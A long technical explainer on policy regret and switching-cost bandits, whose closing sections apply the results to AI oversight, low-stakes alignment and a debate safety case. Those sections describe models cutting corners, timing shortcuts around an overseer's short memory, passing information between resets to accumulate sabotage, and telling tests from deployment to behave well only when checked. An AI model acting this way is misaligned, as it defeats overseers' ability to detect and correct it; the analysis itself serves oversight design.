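Even in small games, the bound is informative only with a lot of data. In a game with five steps, three states, κ = 1, and two actions and three possible signals for each player, d is about 1,600 and β about 1,350, ignoring constants, logarithms, the adversary's memory and the parameters of its response. With these values, the bound falls below the largest possible regret only after about 2.2 million episodes. The method is also impractical to compute in general, because finding the best policy is very hard even when the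 model is known.

### Why this does not contradict the T^{2/3} bound

A √T rate is possible against adversaries with a fixed rule of response and longer memories, even though bandits with switching costs have T^{2/3} regret against an adversary that remembers only one past action. Switching costs lead to the higher rate because the losses in the T^{2/3} lower bound drift, so the learner can't compare an old loss from one action with a new loss from the other and has to keep switching.

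The response map R is the same in every round, and every episode starts from the same distribution of states, so no drift can carry over from one episode to the next. Old data stay valid, and the learner can compare two policies after playing each for one long run.

The same reasoning works for ordinary bandits. If the loss is a fixed function of the last m + 1 actions plus independent noise, the learner can use the staged elimination that works for independently drawn losses, ignoring the first m losses of each run. With two actions and a million rounds, it makes at most ten runs, so an adversary with a memory of 100 adds at most about 1,000 to its regret. With the block method, which allows for drift, the same memory adds about 62,400 at the recommended block length of 1,603.

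The √T rate therefore depends on the rule staying the same. If a learner relies on old data while the underlying losses drift, it may choose the wrong policy, and the T^{2/3} lower bound applies again.

### Repeated policy regret

The results so far compare the learner with one fixed action or policy. In a repeated game without episodes, this comparison leaves out strategies that respond to what the other player did. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and then copies the opponent's last action. Liu and colleagues use a version of the game in which each player gets 0.6 per round if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0.

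Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and get 0.6 each per round. Their standard regret grows by 0.4 per round, because defecting against an opponent who kept cooperating would give 1. Against tit-for-tat, however, constant defection would give 1 in the first round and 0.2 in each round afterward, and alternating between defection and cooperation would average only 0.5.

Liu and colleagues propose a measure called repeated policy regret, which compares the learner with the best strategy in hindsight. That strategy may depend on the history of play and may change over time. The opponents react to it as they would have in the real game. By this measure, the two tit-for-tat players have sublinear regret.

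Such a demanding comparison requires that the comparison strategy not change too quickly. Otherwise, an opponent could toss a coin before the game to choose heads or tails for each round. A strategy chosen in hindsight would match every toss, while no learner could match more than half on average. The opponents and the comparison strategy also can't have perfect memory. The paper's algorithms mostly assume the fading memory described earlier, in which old actions have less and less influence.

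This assumption also limits how strongly the adversary can react to the most recent round. Under the paper's definition, changing the entire history can change an action's probability by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ), where γ is below 1. Strict tit-for-tat violates this for every γ because its probability of cooperating drops from 1 to 0 after a single defection. A softer version that cooperates with probability 2/3 after cooperation and 1/3 after defection is allowed if γ is at least 1/2.

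Besides the general but possibly intractable method mentioned earlier, the paper offers two more practical ones.

One method minimizes a local version of the measure, which is how much the learner would have gained by deviating in a single round and then returning to its own strategy. This makes the problem linear, so the learner can improve its strategy in small steps. For two players, the guarantee requires γ to be at most 1/8. A softened tit-for-tat player could then barely react, since at its most responsive it would cooperate with probability 53% after cooperation and 47% after defection. The guarantee also needs very long games. With two actions each and a history of six rounds, reducing the bound on average local regret to about 0.12 takes nearly 5 billion rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, even if the total change in the comparison strategy is only 1.

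The other method minimizes repeated policy regret itself, but it requires the opponents' strategies to change slowly as well. An opponent with a fixed rule meets this requirement. All players must also have limited memory and give every action some minimum probability. The learner treats the recent history as the state of a Markov game and optimizes how often each combination of history and actions occurs. If the opponents' strategies and the comparison strategy change by a total of V, average regret falls to ε after about V/ε⁴ rounds. For a fixed V, total regret therefore grows as T^{3/4}, faster than the √T achieved against a fixed policy in Markov games.

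If every player has low repeated policy regret, their strategies form an approximate equilibrium of the repeated game. After any history, no player could gain much by switching to another strategy that also changes slowly over time.

Liu and colleagues also tested the local measure in a game called Stag Hunt. If both players hunt stag, each gets 1, and if both hunt hare, each gets 0.5. If only one hunts stag, that player gets 0.1 and the other gets 0.8. The game has one equilibrium where both hunt stag and another where both hunt hare, but stag is the better choice for a player only if the other hunts it more than two thirds of the time. Liu and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations from random starting strategies and found that minimizing local regret can lead both players toward the stag equilibrium.

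## November 2026: the exact rate for switching costs

For bandits with switching costs and losses between 0 and 1, the best upper and lower bounds on regret had differed by a factor of order log T since 2013. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, published in November 2026 by Chenyu Gan of Tsinghua University, closed this gap. With k actions, T rounds and a cost of 1 per switch, the minimax regret is, up to constant factors, the smaller of T and

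k^{1/3} × T^{2/3} / (ln(2 + T/k))^{2/3}.

The true rate lies between the two earlier bounds. The table compares them for two actions and a million rounds, ignoring constants.

| | Rate | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier upper bound, from playing in blocks | k^{1/3} × T^{2/3} | 12,600 |
| Minimax regret | k^{1/3} × T^{2/3} / (ln(2 + T/k))^{2/3} | 2,260 |
| Earlier lower bound | k^{1/3} × T^{2/3} / ln T | 910 |

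Gan considers the new upper bound the more interesting half of the result, because it shows that playing a single action throughout each block is not optimal. Gan used large language models for some of the calculations and to refine and review the proofs.

### The optimality claim it refutes

Rouyer, Seldin and Cesa-Bianchi (2021) had claimed in *An Algorithm for Stochastic and Adversarial Bandits with Switching Costs* that simple blocks achieve the minimax regret within constant factors. Their algorithm, Tsallis-Switch, runs Tsallis-INF on blocks of increasing length. With two actions, the first block lasts 2 rounds, and after a million rounds the blocks last about 120. The regret is of order k^{1/3} × T^{2/3}, plus a smaller term of order √(kT).

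This upper bound is correct, but they cited the lower bound of Dekel and colleagues without its division by log T, which made the two bounds appear to match. Amir, Azov and colleagues in 2022 and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues in 2026 were more careful, describing the T^{2/3} rate as optimal only up to logarithmic factors.

Tsallis-Switch still has two advantages over Gan's algorithm. It doesn't require T in advance, and its regret grows only as T^{1/3} if there is a single best action and the expected differences between the actions' losses stay constant. Gan's algorithm comes with no better guarantee for easier losses.

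### Comparing losses on either side of a switch

A learner using simple blocks adds up its losses over each block and compares the totals. If the losses of all actions drift together, much of the difference between two blocks may come from the drift. The losses just before and just after a switch are easier to compare because they have had little time to drift, but the learner gives them no extra weight.

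Gan's learner instead picks two candidate actions in each block and switches between them at a random time. A block of four rounds shows how this works. Suppose the candidates have these losses:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The learner treats the block as a circle, so round 4 comes just before round 1. It picks a starting round at random, plays A for two rounds from there, and plays B in the other two. It then takes A's average loss over a short window after the start and subtracts B's average loss over an equally long window before the start.

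| A starts in | Rounds with A | Rounds with B | Difference, windows of 1 | Difference, windows of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Round 2 | 2, 3 | 4, 1 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Round 3 | 3, 4 | 1, 2 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| Round 4 | 4, 1 | 2, 3 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Average | | | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A single comparison can be far off, but both columns average 0.20. Multiplying by the four rounds gives 0.8, the true difference between the totals. The average gives the true difference for any losses. With windows of one round, each of A's four losses is equally likely to be the one just after the start, and each of B's is equally likely to be the one just before it, so the expected difference is A's average loss minus B's. A longer window averages several such pairs, so its expected difference is the same.

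The random start is essential. If the learner always started A in round 4, its estimate from one-round windows would be 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, three times the true difference.

### More weight near the switch

In a longer block, the learner makes this comparison with windows of 1, 2, 4 and so on, up to about half the square root of the block length, and averages the results. In a block of 64 rounds, it uses windows of 1, 2 and 4 rounds. The loss right after the switch is in all three windows, so its total weight is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75. The next loss has a weight of 0.75, and the two after that have 0.25 each. The losses before the switch have the same weights with a minus sign. The learner doesn't use the other 56 losses in the comparison.

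To see why several window lengths help, suppose the losses of both actions rise and fall together in a regular wave. Windows much shorter than the wave produce little error because the losses are almost the same on either side of the switch. Windows much longer than the wave also produce little error because the rises and falls average out. Only windows about as long as the wave produce a large error.

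Any pattern of losses over a block is a sum of such waves. Gan uses this to prove that when the learner adds up comparisons over J window lengths, the typical error from shared movements stays below a fixed constant, however large J is. The difference the learner wants to measure appears in every comparison, so its total grows in proportion to J. Averaging the comparisons therefore divides the variance from shared movements by J², whereas averaging J independent measurements would divide it only by J.

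The logarithm in the new rate comes from J, which is about half the base-2 logarithm of the block length. All these window lengths are needed because the multi-scale random walk from the lower bound has steps at every power of two.

### Choosing the candidates

The learner chooses its candidates so that making comparisons doesn't change how often it plays each action on average. Suppose there are two actions, and its current target probabilities are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. It draws one candidate with these probabilities. It draws the other with probabilities 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, which are the averages of the target probabilities and 0.5.

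The two candidates are both A with probability 0.63 and both B with probability 0.03. In either case, the learner plays that action for the whole block and doesn't update its probabilities. With the remaining probability of 0.34, the candidates differ, and the learner plays A for 27/34 of the block and B for the rest. Overall, A's share of the rounds is 0.63 + 0.34 × 27/34 = 0.9, as intended. Apart from a small rounding error, the comparisons add only the switching costs to the learner's loss.

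If one candidate gets only a few rounds, the longer windows partly overlap the other candidate's rounds, and the learner rescales the estimate to keep it unbiased. After the block, the learner updates its probabilities from the estimated difference, using the same kind of rule as Tsallis-INF.

### Detours

Using several window lengths reduces errors from movements that both candidates share, but not errors from changes in the difference between them. Suppose that in a block of 64 rounds, A loses 1 and B loses 0 in eight consecutive rounds, and both lose 0 otherwise, so the true difference over the block is 8. If A starts in one of the first five of those eight rounds, all three windows show a difference of 1, and the estimate is 64. For most other starts, all three show 0, and the estimate is 0. The estimate still averages 8, but its variance is large, and adding windows doesn't help because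 they all cover the same few rounds.

This happens when actions with high losses in one round also tend to have high losses a few rounds later. To measure this tendency, draw an action with the learner's current probabilities and take the covariance between its losses in the two rounds. The variance of the estimates contains a sum of these covariances over pairs of nearby rounds. Without a remedy, this sum would cancel the gain from the weighted comparisons.

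Gan's learner doesn't reduce this variance. Instead, it takes advantage of the same covariances to lower its actual loss. If a high loss now makes a high loss soon afterward more likely, the learner benefits from leaving its current action for a while. Gan calls this a detour:

1. At the start of the block, the learner picks one round at random. If the comparison uses the loss from that round, there is no detour in this block.
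2. Otherwise, after seeing its loss in that round, the learner triggers a detour with probability equal to the loss. A loss of 0.7 does so 70% of the time.
3. It draws an action with its current probabilities and plays it for a short random number of rounds, which may be zero. Then it returns to the planned action.
4. It ends the detour early if it would otherwise run into a round used in the comparison or the next planned switch.

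An example shows why the trigger depends on the loss. Suppose the learner is equally likely to be playing A or B, and that A loses 1 and B loses 0 in this round and the next. Without detours, its expected loss in the next round is 0.5. If it instead draws a new action with probability equal to its current loss, it always redraws when playing A and never when playing B. Half of the redraws move it from A to B, so its expected loss in the next round falls to 0.25.

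The reduction of 0.25 equals the covariance between the two rounds' losses. If the losses were reversed in the next round, the covariance would be −0.25, and the same rule would raise the expected loss by 0.25. If the losses in the two rounds were unrelated, the rule would not change the expected loss.

Gan sets the probabilities of the detour lengths so that the change in loss matches the sum of covariances from the estimates, with the opposite sign. The two cancel in the regret bound for any sequence of losses, leaving at most 1.52 per block. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' algorithm for strongly revealing feedback graphs uses a tilt to offset estimation errors in a similar way.

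Detours also let the learner react before the end of a block, which simple blocks don't allow. If the adversary keeps each action's loss constant within a block of length τ, it can force regret of order √(kTτ) on a learner using simple blocks. At the usual block length of about (T/k)^{1/3}, this is k^{1/3} × T^{2/3}, with no logarithmic saving.

### Balancing the two costs

The planned actions require at most two switches within a block, and a detour adds at most two more. With one possible switch between blocks, the learner makes at most five switches per block. These switches and the 1.52 from above add at most 6.52 per block to the regret.

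The learner must also update its probabilities in small steps so that errors in the estimates don't mislead it. Small steps delay its move to the best action, and the regret from this delay is of order kτ²/ln²τ. If τ divides T, the full bound is

864 × kτ²/ln²τ + 6.52 × T/τ.

Up to constants, the two terms are equal when τ³ = (T/k) × ln²τ, so τ is of order (T/k)^{1/3} × (ln(T/k))^{2/3}. Both terms are then of order k^{1/3} × T^{2/3}/(ln(T/k))^{2/3}, which is the new rate.

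Without the division by ln²τ, the same calculation would give blocks of length (T/k)^{1/3} and the old rate. The more accurate estimates allow blocks longer by a factor of about (ln(T/k))^{2/3}, so the learner switches less often by the same factor.

### The lower bound

To prove that no learner can do better, Gan changes the adversary of Dekel and colleagues in two ways.

The first change makes the random steps larger, which better hides the best action. The original adversary used steps so small that it would probably never have to clip a loss to keep it between 0 and 1. But regret is a sum over rounds, so clipping only has to be unlikely in each individual round.

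Gan therefore limits only the variance of the walk's value in each round, to 1/64. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the walk is more than 7/16 from its starting value in any given round is then at most 4/49, so clipping reduces the average gap by at most about 8%. For two actions and a million rounds, the steps have a standard deviation of 0.029 instead of 0.0056, so the learner needs about 26 times as many switches to detect a gap of the same size.

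The improved rate follows from the earlier rough formula for regret, (k × σ²/w)^{1/3} × T^{2/3}, where σ² is the variance of a step and w is the width of the walk. The width is still of order log T, but σ² is now of order 1/log T instead of 1/log² T, so the regret is of order k^{1/3} × T^{2/3}/(log T)^{2/3} instead of k^{1/3} × T^{2/3}/log T.

The second change is to split the game into k segments of nearly equal length and restart the walk in each. The logarithm then depends on the segment length, T/k, instead of T. This matters when there are many actions. With a million rounds and 100,000 actions, ln(2 + T/k) is about 2.5, while ln T is 13.8. Restarting gives the learner some extra information by letting it compare its first losses in each segment with a known starting value, but the k restarts together give no more information than k/2 additional switches would.

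The proof ends with a short calculation. Let M be the learner's expected number of switches in a game where all actions have the same loss, which is also its regret in that game. When one action is secretly better, Gan shows that the learner's regret, averaged over the possible best actions, is at least Γ/120 − M/144, where Γ = (kT²/d²)^{1/3} and d is the number of binary digits in the segment length. Suppose the adversary chooses the game with equal losses with probability 1/145 and a game with a hidden best action otherwise. Then M cancels, and the expected regret is at least 6Γ/725 however often the learner switches.

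### The size of the gain

The theorem determines the growth rate, but its constants are far apart. It gives an upper bound of 310 times the formula and a lower bound of 1/200 of it. For two actions and a million rounds, these are about 702,000 and 11. The upper bound is much weaker than the guarantees of simpler methods:

| Method | Guaranteed regret, including switches |
|---|---|
| Gan's algorithm, bound in the theorem | 702,000 |
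| One random action for the whole game | 500,000 |
| Gan's algorithm, blocks of 32, bound before simplification | 351,000 |
| Tsallis-Switch | 75,200 |
| EXP3 in blocks of 113, with Sato and Ito's bound | 26,700 |

The third row uses the formula with 864 and 6.52 directly, at the block length from the proof. This halves the bound, but the bound for EXP3 in simple blocks is still about 13 times lower.

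The large constants in the proof are one reason. Another is that with blocks of 32 rounds, the learner uses only two window lengths, 1 and 2, so averaging over them helps little. Ten window lengths would require blocks of about a million rounds. Detours are also rare, since at most one block in eight has one, and it lasts a single round.

With the constants in the two theorems, the new regret bound falls below that of Tsallis-Switch only after about 10^197 rounds. Gan's algorithm may do better in practice than its bound, but the paper reports no experiments. On current evidence, simple blocks remain the better choice for any realistic game.

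The new lower bound is nearly twice the earlier one at a million rounds, but still small. It exceeds the ordinary bandit bound after about a trillion rounds, instead of 400 trillion.

### Adversaries with general memory

The theorem applies to losses that the adversary fixes in advance, plus a known cost for each switch. The learner sees its underlying loss separately from this cost, so switching doesn't distort its comparisons. A general adversary with memory m can also change the losses in the m rounds after a switch, and Gan's algorithm gives the most weight to losses near the switch.

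Suppose an adversary with a memory of 1 adds 0.5 to the loss in the first round after each switch from B to A, and doesn't react otherwise. In a block of 64 rounds, that round's loss has a weight of 1.75 out of a total of 3. When the learner switches from B to A within the block, its estimate of how much A's loss exceeds B's rises by 64 × 0.5 × 1.75/3, or about 18.7, although the adversary added only 0.5. This would make A look worse than B by an extra 0.29 per round. In a simple block, the same reaction would add only 0.5 to the recorded total, and a learner that knows m could discard the affected round.

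A similar problem arises in engineering when a learner switches between controllers for a physical system. The system needs time to settle after each switch, so the first measurements partly reflect the previous controller. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) notes that earlier methods with bandit feedback used blocks partly to reduce the effect of this settling period on their evaluations.

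If the learner knows m, an obvious remedy is to skip the first m rounds after each switch before starting the window. Because the start is random, the comparison would still be unbiased for the losses each action has once the adversary has adjusted to it. Windows much shorter than m would no longer be useful, because the losses could drift too far during the skipped rounds. In a block of 1,024 rounds, the learner normally uses windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 rounds. With m = 4, it would keep only those of 4, 8 and 16. For a fixed m, the number of useful windows would still grow with the logarithm of the block length, so the saving could remain.

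The learner would also have to avoid triggering detours in the m rounds after a switch, when its loss may be distorted, and end each detour at least m rounds before the next round used in a comparison. Each detour could raise the loss for up to m rounds after it begins and again after it ends. For a fixed m, this adds only a constant per block, but it isn't clear how the best bound would depend on m. Nobody appears to have published a proof for such an algorithm.

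An earlier result suggests that unreliable feedback after a switch need not be a serious obstacle. *The Blinded Bandit* (Dekel, Hazan and Koren, 2014) studies a learner that cannot see its loss in any round in which it switches actions. The learner tosses a fair coin for each round and may switch only when tails is followed by heads. It updates its probabilities only from the round just before each such opportunity, when it cannot be switching. Its regret is at most 6√(Tk ln k), or about 7,100 for two actions and a million rounds, so the √T rate still holds.

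In that game, however, switching is free and the learner doesn't compare losses across a switch. The result shows that losing feedback after a switch doesn't by itself raise the rate to T^{2/3}, but it gives little information about the logarithm.

Other methods for general memory haven't removed the logarithmic gap either. In *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for MTS with Bandit Access to Multiple Predictors*, Coşa and Eliáš replace fixed blocks with short tests at random times. In each test, the learner repeats a random action until the adversary remembers nothing else, then records that action's loss. The policy regret is of order (mk ln k)^{1/3} × T^{2/3}, the same as for EXP3 in simple blocks when the learner knows m.

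Gan's lower bound does apply to general adversaries with memory of at least 1, because switching costs are a special case of memory 1. For a fixed memory of at least 1 and a fixed number of actions, the minimax policy regret therefore lies between orders (T/ln T)^{2/3} and T^{2/3}. A general adversary might force the higher rate by distorting the losses that are most informative under switching costs alone. As of early December 2026, no published follow-up appears to have settled the exact rate.

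## What the rates imply for oversight that reacts to recent behavior

Developers can keep checking AI systems after release and retrain them when they misbehave. Some arguments for relying on this oversight use standard regret bounds. The results on policy regret help identify when those arguments work.

### Low-stakes alignment

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made one such argument in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. This requires, among other things, that AI systems can't quickly seize resources or corrupt their own training. If new inputs make a system behave badly for a while, its developers can retrain it on those inputs before the harm adds up. The main remaining problem is finding a training signal that rewards the right behavior.

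The formal version uses three quantities:

- U_t(y) is the expected total utility if the system outputs y in step t and acts as an aligned system would in every later step.
- ρ is the most that U_t can differ between two outputs.
- k is the delay, in steps, before developers can retrain the system on new data. (Elsewhere k is the number of actions.)

The goal is to keep total utility over T steps within order ρ × k × √T of what an aligned system would achieve. If ρ = 1, the delay k is 10 steps and T is one million, the allowed gap is 10,000, or 0.01 per step, ignoring constants.

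Suppose we replace an aligned system's outputs with the real system's outputs, one step at a time. Replacing the output in step t lowers the total by the difference in U_t between the two outputs. After T replacements, the total is what the real system achieved, so its shortfall is the sum of these T differences. A regret bound would be enough because online learning bounds limit sums of this kind.

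Christiano acknowledges two gaps in the argument. The √T bound for gradient descent requires convex losses, which neural networks don't have. He expects a similar bound for them but can't prove it. Developers also can't calculate U_t exactly, because it may take years to find out whether a decision was right. Low stakes don't guarantee safety either, since thousands of small changes that nobody understands can add up to a disaster.

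### The debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), outlines one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The argument relies on low-stakes alignment. Two AI systems debate whether an answer is true, and a simulated human judge decides which one wins the reward. This is meant to make honesty the winning strategy.

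Training continues after deployment. Debates evaluate every action the agent takes, and the developers retrain it every k steps. The regret bound they suggest is of order

ρk√T + ρε′T,

where ε′ is the share of errors that remains after training. The second term is linear in T, so more retraining data alone won't make the average regret vanish. With retraining every 10 steps and an error rate of 1%, it overtakes the first term after a million steps, ignoring constants.

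The safety case therefore also has to show that the remaining errors can't cause a disaster. The agent works in a datacenter with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacenter. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%, and sabotage takes 50 bad actions. The agent makes about 10 errors per run, which is too few for sabotage. But if it could pass information between runs, five runs would give it the 50 it needs. Buhl and colleagues warn that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that separate copies might coordinate without communicating because they are the same system. They don't think current techniques can support a strong version of the whole argument.

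UK AISI's May 2025 research agenda lists online training to handle changes in the inputs as an open problem, and does not consider it a complete solution when a single dishonest output could do serious harm. Learning theory usually treats the remaining errors as randomly distributed, but a capable model might choose where to make them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) still calls online learning promising for handling new inputs, but argues that alignment research lacks safe opportunities to learn from mistakes. Deciding that a new model is safe is not low-stakes, because if researchers are wrong, they may deploy it before anyone finds the error.

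### When behavior changes later inputs

In Christiano's argument, U_t includes everything that follows from an output. A reviewer who rates each output separately gives a different signal. Regret on those ratings is standard regret. It compares the system with an aligned one facing the same inputs and checks, even if the system's own behavior caused them.

The game of C and D, which Christiano doesn't use, shows how much this matters. Suppose an aligned system would always play C. Playing D once lowers the current loss by 0.2 and raises the next by 0.6, so D is worse than C by 0.4 when measured by U_t. If training uses U_t, a √T regret bound limits the number of D's to order √T. If training uses only the current loss, D looks better by 0.2, and a √T regret bound limits the number of C's to order √T instead.

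In the debate safety case, the outcome depends on what the debates evaluate. One suggestion is to debate whether an action is the right next step for answering the research question. A judge could account for the project's later steps but might not consider whether the action makes reviewers less attentive next week.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives an argument, not an experimental result, for how such an effect could arise. If working with AI agents makes people worse at judging them, training on those people's preferences would increasingly reward the conditions that make oversight ineffective. The paper recommends auditing approval ratings against independent measures of how well oversight works.

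Low stakes and limited memory are closely related. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and each loss depends only on the current action and the previous m, one action can affect only the current loss and the next m, so ρ is at most m + 1. If the environment's memory is unlimited, ρ can be as large as T, and Christiano's bound no longer guarantees anything.

With ρ = m + 1 and no delay, the bound grows as √T. This is consistent with the T^{2/3} lower bound for bandits because calculating U_t requires knowing what would have happened if the system had acted well from then on, which a bandit learner never sees. Developers who can only observe what actually happened therefore can't assume that the √T rate applies.

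### Oversight as a game with memory

The policy regret theorems are about abstract games, so applying them to AI oversight takes some interpretation. The correspondence below and the conclusions drawn from it are inferences, not published results.

| In the game | In oversight |
|---|---|
| Learner | An AI model that training keeps adjusting |
| Round | One task |
| Action | A way of behaving, such as working carefully or cutting corners |
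| Loss | Whatever training teaches the model to avoid, such as penalties, rejected work or delays |
| Adversary | An overseer whose checks depend on the model's last m behaviors |
| Policy regret | The model's extra loss compared with behaving in the best single way from the start |

The game of C and D describes an overseer who checks a task more strictly if the model cut corners on the previous one. A model with low policy regret will mostly work carefully. Each shortcut adds 0.4 to its total policy regret, so a model with an average policy regret of 0.05 per task takes a shortcut on about one task in eight.

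A model with low standard regret will cut corners almost every time. Each shortcut triggers a strict check on the next task, but that check applies whether or not the model takes a shortcut there, so it doesn't make taking one look worse. Larger penalties wouldn't help, because they still wouldn't count against the shortcuts that caused them. An overseer might wrongly conclude that the penalties are too small.

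The overseer can fix this by assigning the 0.6 loss to the task on which the model cut corners. Careful work then has a loss of 0.2 and cutting corners a loss of 0.6, whatever the model did before. The two kinds of regret are therefore equal, and the faster √T rate applies. This requires the overseer to find the shortcut before the training signal for that task is final, which isn't always possible.

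### How many tasks a guarantee takes

If total regret grows as √T, reducing average regret per round to ε takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds. If total regret grows as T^{2/3}, it takes on the order of 1/ε³ rounds, so halving ε requires eight times as many rounds instead of four.

The constants come from the bounds for EXP3 in blocks. For k actions, solving them for T gives:

- (m + 1)³ × 7k ln k / ε³ rounds if the learner doesn't know m and uses the standard block length;
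- 6.75 × m × 7k ln k / ε³ rounds if it knows m;
- 7k ln k / ε² rounds if the adversary has no memory and the learner uses ordinary EXP3.

For two ways of behaving, the results are:

| Average regret ε | No memory | m = 10, known | m = 10, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 970 | 655,000 | 12.9 million |
| 0.05 | 3,880 | 5.24 million | 103 million |
| 0.01 | 97,000 | 655 million | 12.9 billion |

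A model that handles a million tasks a day would reach 5.24 million tasks in less than a week. At 100 tasks a week, getting there would take about a thousand years. A bound like this could therefore be useful for a heavily used model that gets feedback on every task, but not for an occasional audit.

Telling the model how far back the overseer looks would reduce the number of rounds needed by a factor of about 20 in this example. The difference grows quickly with m, because the number of rounds is proportional to m if the model knows it and to (m + 1)³ otherwise. For m = 100 and ε = 0.05, the bounds give 52 million rounds if the model knows m and 80 billion if it doesn't. An upper bound on m is enough, because the model uses m only to choose the block length. If it knows only that m is at most 20, it can choose the block length for m = 20, and 10.5 million rounds are enough for any memory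 up to that length.

These numbers are sufficient for the guarantee, but a learner may need far fewer. Sato and Ito's newer bound for EXP3 reduces every figure in the table by a factor of 3.5, so 5.24 million rounds becomes 1.5 million. The constants in the lower bounds are so small that, for ε = 0.05, the bounds don't rule out success within a few rounds. The theory establishes that the required number of rounds grows roughly as 1/ε³ when ε is small, but it doesn't determine how many tasks a particular model would need.

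### Sanctions, long memories and surprise checks

An overseer who never lifts a sanction has unlimited memory. If one early mistake leads to strict treatment forever, regardless of later behavior, the impossibility result applies and no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret. The model can't learn from the sanction because good behavior no longer reduces its losses.

This doesn't mean overseers should always forgive, because policy regret measures the model's losses, while the overseer may want to shut down a dangerous system permanently to protect people. An overseer can also prevent the early mistake by training the model on the rule before it faces real tasks.

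A short memory also has drawbacks for the overseer. Suppose checks become strict for m tasks after every shortcut and then return to normal. A model that has learned this rule can cut corners once, work carefully for m tasks and then cut corners again, so that every shortcut happens under normal checks. Over a million tasks, it can do this about 91,000 times if m = 10 and about 1,000 times if m = 1,000. A longer memory also helps the overseer notice patterns that don't show up in any small group of tasks.

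The results on fixed response rules show that a long memory adds far less to regret when the rule is stable. An overseer who wants to take much older behavior into account should therefore not change standards from week to week without a good reason.

But a model can also learn to exploit a stable rule. Low policy regret means that it finds behavior with a low loss, and that behavior may be evading the checks. If the overseer discovers a loophole, closing it is worth the extra learning time. The case for a stable rule is strongest when the overseer has good evidence that careful work gives the lowest loss.

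An overseer can make surprise checks and still follow a stable rule, as long as the frequency of checks stays the same. Suppose careful work has a loss of 0.2. Cutting corners has a loss of 1 if the overseer checks the task and 0 otherwise, and the overseer checks 30% of tasks at random. The model can't predict the next check, but cutting corners has an average loss of 0.3, which is 0.1 worse than careful work. After about 84 shortcuts, the typical error in the model's estimate of that average is 0.05, half of the difference. The overseer can announce the 30% rate without revealing which tasks it will check.

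The checks remain a surprise only if the model can't recognize them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) describes test scenarios that none of the evaluated models could reliably distinguish from real deployment. If a later model could tell tests from deployment, it could work carefully on the tests and carelessly elsewhere, and the overseer's measured losses would no longer reflect its behavior on real tasks.

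### When the overseer learns and the model adapts

The roles can also be reversed, so that the overseer chooses among inspection policies and the model adapts to them. Policy regret then compares the overseer's results with those that a single policy would have produced if used from the start, including the model's reactions to it. A policy that catches many violations in its first week may catch few once the model has learned to evade it. With the block method, the overseer would keep each policy for longer than the model's memory, so that most of the results reflect the model's behavior after it has adapted.

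*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* studies a similar problem in banking. A regulator freezes suspicious accounts, and money launderers respond by splitting transfers, changing routes or opening new accounts. The paper assumes that they respond only after a delay of δ periods and that each adaptation lasts at least δ periods, so they can adapt at most T/δ times. The bound on the regulator's standard regret is of order

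√(T × A ln A) + δT(1 − γ)²,

where A is the number of adaptation strategies and γ, a number below 1, determines how slowly the regulator discounts older risk scores.

The paper describes this regret as sublinear when γ is close to 1. For any fixed γ, however, the second term is linear in T. With the paper's estimates of δ = 2.8 and γ = 0.87, it is about 0.047 per period, ignoring constants, however long the game lasts. To keep it to order √T, 1 − γ would have to shrink as T^{−1/4}, to about 0.03 after a million periods. (The proof also appears to include an unnecessary factor of δ, since T/δ adaptations costing δ(1 − γ)² each add up to T(1 − γ)².)

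A slow adversary can still remember everything, although the paper also treats the delay as a limit on the adversary's memory. In the impossibility proof, for example, the adversary could wait 30 rounds before punishing a bad first action. With two actions and 1,000 rounds, it would still force a policy regret of 485. Limiting how often an adversary adapts helps only if it also stops reacting to old actions.

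In the paper's simulation with synthetic bank transactions, launderers reduced a measure of detection quality by 13.7% when the regulator used a fixed threshold and by 1.2% when it used the proposed method with γ = 0.9. This illustrates the risk of a fixed rule that an adversary can learn to evade, though the simulation covers only two days of transactions.

### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

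Low-stakes arguments don't apply to irreversible mistakes. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) let the learner ask a mentor what to do. Each round's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the goal is to maximize the product of the payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding it in every round.

A small average loss isn't enough for this goal. If the risk is 0.1% per round, the chance of getting through 10,000 rounds is only about 1 in 22,000. Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret to approach zero as T grows, while ordinary learning theory requires this only of average regret.

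The learner never sees its payoffs, so it can learn only from the mentor. It must also be able to apply the mentor's advice to similar inputs. The paper assumes that using advice given for another input lowers the payoff by at most L times the distance between the two inputs. With L = 0.5 and a distance of 0.1, the risk of catastrophe rises by at most 5 percentage points.

Even with this assumption, a learner that asks the mentor for help in a vanishing share of rounds can do arbitrarily badly in the worst case. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary online learning, the total regret and the share of rounds with questions can both approach zero. For some broader classes, this also requires a limit on how precisely the adversary can choose the inputs.

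Asking for help solves the problem in the impossibility proof. If a mentor knows the safe first action, one question in round 1 is enough, however long the adversary remembers. This suggests letting an AI model consult its overseer before taking an action that might have permanent consequences, instead of relying on later sanctions.

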